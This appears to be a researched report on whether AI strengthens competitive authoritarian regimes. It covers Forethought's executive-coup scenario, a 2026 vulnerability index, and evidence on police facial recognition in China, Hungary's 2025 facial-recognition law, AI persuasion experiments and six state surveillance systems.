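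Forethought illustrates its argument with a story about an executive coup, in which a sitting head of government seizes power beyond constitutional limits. A head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and gains sole access to its best systems. The governing party wins landslides with finely targeted messages, while the government watches the population and takes selected opponents to court. At this stage, the country is competitive authoritarian if the opposition can still compete and has some chance of winning. It becomes fully authoritarian after the leader stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power, invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

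Hadshar described a different future for the United States in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards the technology companies that run them. Almost nobody has a job, and voters pick whoever offers the most generous state handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Hadshar uses Russia as a comparison for a world in which elections no longer matter much. Levitsky and Way classify Russia as fully authoritarian.

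Iran may be a closer comparison for the American scenario, because company owners in Hadshar's story would limit elected politicians much as clerics do in Iran. A governing party might well lose an election, but the winners would decide little of importance. Competitive authoritarianism describes such a country poorly, because the concept is about incumbents who abuse the state, and these incumbents have lost much of their power.

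Levitsky and Way's theory also suggests a danger for countries that are already competitive authoritarian. They compare autocratic regimes to the houses of the three little pigs, and democracy movements to the wolf, because a regime's survival depends on its own strength as well as on the strength of its opponents. Many of the weaker regimes stay competitive only because of pluralism by default, meaning that their rulers lack the police and informants to suppress opposition. If AI made up for that lack, those rulers might end the competition altogether. AI could therefore turn some democracies into competitive authoritarian regimes and some competitive authoritarian regimes into fully authoritarian ones, so the number of competitive authoritarian regimes could rise or fall.

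A government that can't pay its police may struggle to run a surveillance network, but it can buy much of one abroad. In 2019, Feldstein found that Chinese companies were exporting AI surveillance technology to at least 54 of the 90 countries he studied. He warned that governments dependent on it would face more pressure to align with China. Levitsky and Way use the term "black knight" for a power that shields autocrats from Western pressure with economic, military or diplomatic support. A supplier of surveillance systems could act as a black knight and also strengthen the state at home.

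Greater capacity doesn't always lead to full authoritarianism. Malaysia's police contained the large protest movement of 1998, yet the country continued to hold competitive elections. Rulers may keep elections because voters value them or because abolishing them would harm relations with other countries, and AI would not remove either reason.

### Measuring which countries are vulnerable

In 2026 a small group of researchers published a pilot index of countries' vulnerability to democratic backsliding amplified by AI. It covers 27 countries and uses 117 indicators, of which 29 are specific to AI and 88 measure the general health of democracy. The researchers grouped the indicators under five headings: economic inequality, the information environment, divisions among elites, state capacity and polarisation. Higher scores mean less vulnerability. Denmark scored highest, at 86.2, and China lowest,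 at 28.6. The top ten were all liberal democracies.

That ranking partly reflects the index's design. The researchers included the general indicators so that authoritarian countries would score worse than democracies with the same level of AI. The index therefore isn't independent evidence that democratic institutions protect a country against AI.

The ranking also depends on the method of averaging. The researchers used the arithmetic mean, which lets a strong score under one heading make up for a weak one under another. The geometric mean penalises imbalance, so a country with scores of 90 and 40 gets 60 instead of 65. New Zealand, which has a relatively weak score for polarisation, falls from 10th to 19th place under the geometric mean. The ranking changed much less when the researchers varied the weights, the scaling or the treatment of missing data.

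The index's treatment of state capacity is the more serious problem for measuring the danger Forethought describes. The index counts a government as vulnerable if it can't keep up with AI companies as a regulator, while Forethought worries about a government that has gained too much capacity. A country might improve its score by building up an agency that a future incumbent could turn against the opposition. The index's researchers acknowledge that they have not yet included the use of AI inside the executive branch.

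### Rules against partisan use

Forethought proposes that governments use advanced AI only for legitimate state functions, with oversight from several independent parties, and never to consolidate the power of the officials in charge. AI companies could write such limits into their government contracts and the documents that specify how their models should behave. Another proposed rule is that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it.

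The rule about following the law would do little to stop selective enforcement. Each of the 20,000 investigations in the tax example could be lawful, and a partisan choice of targets is hard to see in any single case. Forethought recognises that some misuse shows up only over many sessions, and recommends that companies log use of their systems and review the patterns. To catch a partisan tax agency, reviewers would also need to know which similar taxpayers it had left alone.

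Hadshar's profile and *AI-Enabled Coups* both acknowledge the objection that a leader who wants to abuse AI could first remove the rules. Forethought replies that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that safeguards are harder to remove if they are already in place and impose little burden. It also argues that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts.

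The Hungarian government used licences and contracts to pressure the owner of the news site Origo, which gives reason to doubt how much protection terms of service offer. A government that regulates an AI company and is also one of its large customers could press the company to relax its terms, or take its business elsewhere. 80,000 Hours also notes that giving officials more oversight of AI companies could make a power grab by a company harder but one by the government easier.

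Forethought therefore also recommends sharing powerful AI with legislators, auditors and other independent groups, so that the executive is not alone in having it. A parliamentary opposition could then use AI to check whom the tax agency was investigating, if it could get the records. This would help least where the governing party already controlled parliament and the oversight bodies, as Fidesz did in Hungary.

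## 2019–2026: what AI surveillance, propaganda and administration have done so far

Most evidence on these forecasts comes from countries that are not competitive authoritarian. The best measurements of AI surveillance are from China, which is fully authoritarian, and the large experiments on AI persuasion took place in democracies. Hungary under Viktor Orbán is the main competitive authoritarian case, and the evidence there concerns one law and the marches it was meant to stop. The researchers mostly write about autocracies, weak democracies or "authoritarian practices", so the comparisons with Levitsky and Way's category are this report's.

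### Police AI and protest in China

Police tend to buy surveillance technology where they expect trouble, so a city with a lot of it may also have a lot of protests. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the weather to get around this problem. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, using a database built on news reports, and matched these with police contracts for facial-recognition AI in each prefecture, the level of government below the province. Some kinds of weather make unrest more likely, especially when there is also unrest elsewhere in the country, and the police can't choose the weather. They could therefore check whether protest-friendly weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

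Police AI weakened the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in protest-friendly weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the increase was about 0.69, or a quarter less. Combining the AI with high-resolution cameras cut the effect of the weather by half or more. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect better-run local governments.

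Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. At least for hiring, this supports Feldstein's 2019 prediction that autocrats would need fewer police.

The main result is less certain than its size suggests. In the simplest analysis, it is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, though it meets the usual standard when the researchers account for differences in population. The weather was random, but the police chose where to buy AI, so some other difference between prefectures could explain part of the effect. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

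Recorded dissent in China kept rising as digital surveillance deepened, according to *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), a comment for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). This is compatible with the weather study, because police AI can prevent some protests in a prefecture while unpaid wages, land seizures and pollution push the national total up. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues also concede that surveillance may be preventing other dissent.

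### Who buys the technology

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy. American exports showed no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies were also especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest, when their elections tended to become less fair by measures such as government harassment of the opposition.

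This doesn't show that the technology made the elections less fair, because a government that is increasing its control may buy cameras and harass its opponents for the same reason. Democracies bought the technology too. Among the 100 largest economies, strong democracies made an average of 18 deals each, about twice as many as the other countries, partly because they are richer.

The larger problem with applying the study to competitive authoritarianism is that the study puts closed dictatorships and weak democracies in one group. That group includes competitive authoritarian regimes, but the results don't show whether they behave like the other regimes in it.

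### Hungary's law on facial recognition

On 18 March 2025, Hungary's parliament took one day to pass a law that banned Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition for every type of petty offence, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*. Police could already use it in criminal investigations, since 2015, and for petty offences punishable by jail, since 2024. The new law extended it to offences punishable only by a fine, including attending a banned march.

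In their *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025) to the United Nations, the Hungarian rights groups Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee described how police use facial recognition to identify marchers. Police send an image of a face from their own recordings or a street camera to a system run by the Ministry of Energy. The software compares it with a national register of facial images and returns the five closest matches, from which the police can pick a suspect. A marcher could be fined up to €500, and the state could collect the money as a tax after 30 days even if an appeal was pending. Covering one's face at a demonstration was a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

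Budapest's city government hosted the 2025 Pride as a municipal event, and an estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people marched despite the law, a record, according to ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*. The authorities then announced that they would not take action against participants. Some people may have stayed away out of fear, but others probably came because the government had told them not to. The next Pride, in June 2026 after Orbán had lost power, drew tens of thousands of people, according to ABC News' *Tens of thousands march in the first Budapest Pride* (2026).

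Fining everyone would also have been a huge administrative task. When the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked the police how they would handle thousands of identified demonstrators at once, they replied only that related cases "may be merged". The software could speed up identification, but officials would still have had to process the cases and face the public reaction.

Instead, the authorities pursued organisers, whom they did not need to identify from a crowd. Police investigated Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony. In the city of Pécs, they questioned the organiser of a banned Pride march as a criminal suspect and recommended that prosecutors charge him.

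The change of government ended some of this pressure, but not all of it immediately. In June 2026 the authorities dropped charges against Karácsony (Lavers, 2026, *Charges against Budapest mayor for organizing Pride march dropped*). Later that month, provisions they could use to harass marchers were still in force (HVG, 2026, *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő*).

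In October, Hungary's parliament approved a bill to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions of a 2021 "propaganda" law (Lavers, 2026, *Hungarian lawmakers approve bill to remove anti-LGBTQ provisions from ‘child protection’ law*). The ban on marches relied on those provisions. The 2025 extension of facial recognition is in a separate law on petty offences, so removing the provisions does not in itself repeal the extension. This fits a warning by Carrozza and colleagues that surveillance systems are hard to remove and may outlast the government that installed them.

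### The calibration dilemma

Identifying a person in a photograph is easier than predicting who will become a threat. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that rulers who rely on prediction face a "calibration dilemma". Any system that scores people for risk must flag those above some threshold. A low threshold flags many harmless people, and a high one misses real opponents.

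Suppose a government scans 10 million people, 1,000 of whom are organising protests, with a system that catches 99 percent of the organisers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The system would catch 990 organisers but produce about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged person in a hundred would be an organiser. If the government raised the threshold for flagging someone, the system might wrongly flag only 0.01 percent of non-organisers but catch only 60 percent of organisers. It would then produce about 1,000 false alarms and miss 400 organisers.

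A better system can reduce both missed organisers and false alarms, although Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. Any imperfect system has to trade one error against the other, but if the one in the example still caught 990 organisers while wrongly flagging only 0.01 percent of everyone else, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms instead of 100,000. Cheap AI labour could also examine the flagged people more closely, easing the bottleneck they expect when humans have to check every alert.

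Their other two reasons for doubting prediction are harder to address through engineering. People who know that a system watches for certain words or movements will avoid them. Local officials who want to look competent may feed it misleading data, by hiding incidents when their superiors want calm or exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance.

The dilemma matters less for a government that already knows whom it wants to target. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at confirming a suspect's identity than at finding suspects among millions of people. They write mainly about full autocracies, where opponents have good reason to hide. In a competitive authoritarian regime, many opponents stand for parliament, edit newspapers or sign petitions, so the government can find their names without AI. The risk there is that AI will make them easier to watch or investigate.

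Governments have already used digital systems against people they could identify in advance. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly stopped bank depositors from travelling to a protest by turning their Covid health codes red. The depositors were already an identifiable group, so no prediction was necessary. In Moscow, people who had attended earlier protests reported that police used the metro's facial-recognition system to arrest them before major holidays.

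False alarms may also hurt a competitive authoritarian government more than they hurt a dictatorship. In the example, the 100,000 people wrongly flagged and their families could vote against the government at the next election. This gives such a government another reason to concentrate on known opponents.

### AI persuasion

Experiments in democracies show that AI can change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its effect on opinions by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions by as much as 27 percent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

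In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot changed voters' support for candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, voters who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about ten points.

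These shifts in attitude would not translate directly into votes. The participants had also agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas a party would first have to persuade voters to do so. The finding on tailored arguments gives only limited support to Forethought's story, in which finely targeted messages win the governing party landslide victories.

The experiments measured how persuasive a chatbot can be once a conversation starts, not which parties can reach voters with one, so they don't test for an uneven playing field either. An incumbent could use the state to reach more voters, for example by building a partisan chatbot into public services or blocking the opposition's.

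Orbán's defeat in April 2026 doesn't show whether AI propaganda works in a competitive authoritarian regime, because an election result doesn't show how many votes a party would have received without it. In a hypothetical case, AI-made videos could raise a governing party's share of the vote from 36 to 38 percent, and the party could still lose badly. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare voters who had seen the videos with similar voters who had not.

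Carrozza and colleagues describe how the Chinese state combines censorship with propaganda, using automated filters to remove posts and algorithms to promote its own account of events. Even so, protests against Covid lockdowns spread across the country in 2022. Censors can remove a post within hours, but many people may have seen it by then, and they learn from its removal that it mattered. Demonstrators also adapted by holding up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no text to remove.

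### Six systems in six countries

Evidence on AI in administration consists mainly of case studies. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems, tracing each from idea to current use, to find features that made "authoritarian practices" easier whatever the country's form of government. The table uses their regime types, which they took from democracy indexes.

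| System | Country | Regime type | Some of what they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety licence-plate cameras | United States | Liberal democracy | Police had to give a reason for each search, but the reasons were often too vague to audit |
| Facial-recognition vans | United Kingdom | Electoral democracy | Officers had wide discretion and few binding rules |
| SlimmeCheck, for welfare fraud | Netherlands | Liberal democracy | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
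| Lavender, for military targeting | Israel, used in Gaza | Electoral democracy | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
| IJOP, for policing in Xinjiang | China | Closed autocracy | It combined police, medical and location data to monitor Uyghurs |
| Sfera, for metro payments | Russia | Electoral autocracy | Police used it to detain protesters |

Sania and colleagues found no clear division in the features between democracies and autocracies, although they had expected large differences. Weak oversight and the reuse of data for new purposes appeared in both. The systems also didn't need to be advanced. In Xinjiang, sophisticated cameras collected much of the data, but fairly simple rules determined whom the authorities detained.

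Six cases can show that such features exist in democracies, but not how common they are or whether the form of government matters. The researchers chose systems with enough public information in English, and the systems do very different jobs. They also looked only for features that enable abuse, leaving those that prevent it for later work. A democracy and a dictatorship could therefore look alike in the study even if courts and journalists stopped most abuses in the democracy.

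The six cases seem to differ by country. Amsterdam's city government tested SlimmeCheck for bias, found that it performed worse than the existing method and shut it down. It is the only one of the six systems that officials are known to have formally dismantled. In *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, Bernard (2026) also notes that surveillance for political control and pre-emptive repression appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while safeguards that existed mainly on paper were more of a problem in the American and Israeli ones.

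None of the six is a clear case of competitive authoritarianism. Levitsky and Way consider Russia fully authoritarian, and scholars disagree about the United States. A private company runs the American system, and its customers include local police, businesses and homeowners' associations. This makes the system harder for a president to control and therefore a poor test of what an incumbent can do. Federal agencies have still used informal arrangements with local police to get around state limits on sharing the data.

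The systems also fall well short of what Forethought forecast. They help officials find or select people, but they don't replace large numbers of civil servants or run thousands of investigations on their own. The most worrying forecasts about administration therefore remain largely untested.

### What AI gives the opposition

AI may also help people resist a government. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, argue that AI gives rulers speed, scale and efficiency, but that digital technology also helps citizens organise and expose corruption. They write that corruption revelations and new channels outside the state-controlled media helped defeat Orbán in Hungary. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters using smartphones and social media forced leaders from office.

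These examples are better evidence for the value of phones and social media than for the value of AI. The same is true of some of the evidence on repression. Feldstein and Joshi report that the average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, with increases in democracies such as Italy as well as in China and Russia. They attribute much of the rise to AI, but the score also covers older methods such as internet shutdowns.

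The balance probably depends on what a government could already do before AI. Carrozza and colleagues argue that China built its surveillance on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations, so AI added to control that was already extensive. A government without such a network can now buy parts of a surveillance system ready-made. They conclude that AI helps governments in countries that are becoming more autocratic more than it hinders them. Feldstein and Joshi likewise expect falling costs to make these tools affordable for weaker states.

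That would put pluralism by default at risk. But buying a system is easier than using it well, and in a crisis a ruler may still need people willing to use force. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but many women kept defying it. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, when millions protested in January 2026, the government survived by having protesters shot, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

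There is less evidence that AI helps judges, auditors and legislators restrain a government, and the PRIO comment gives no example. Amsterdam's officials stopped a flawed system with ordinary audits and the authority to act on the results. An auditor with an excellent AI model would still need that authority and protection from dismissal.
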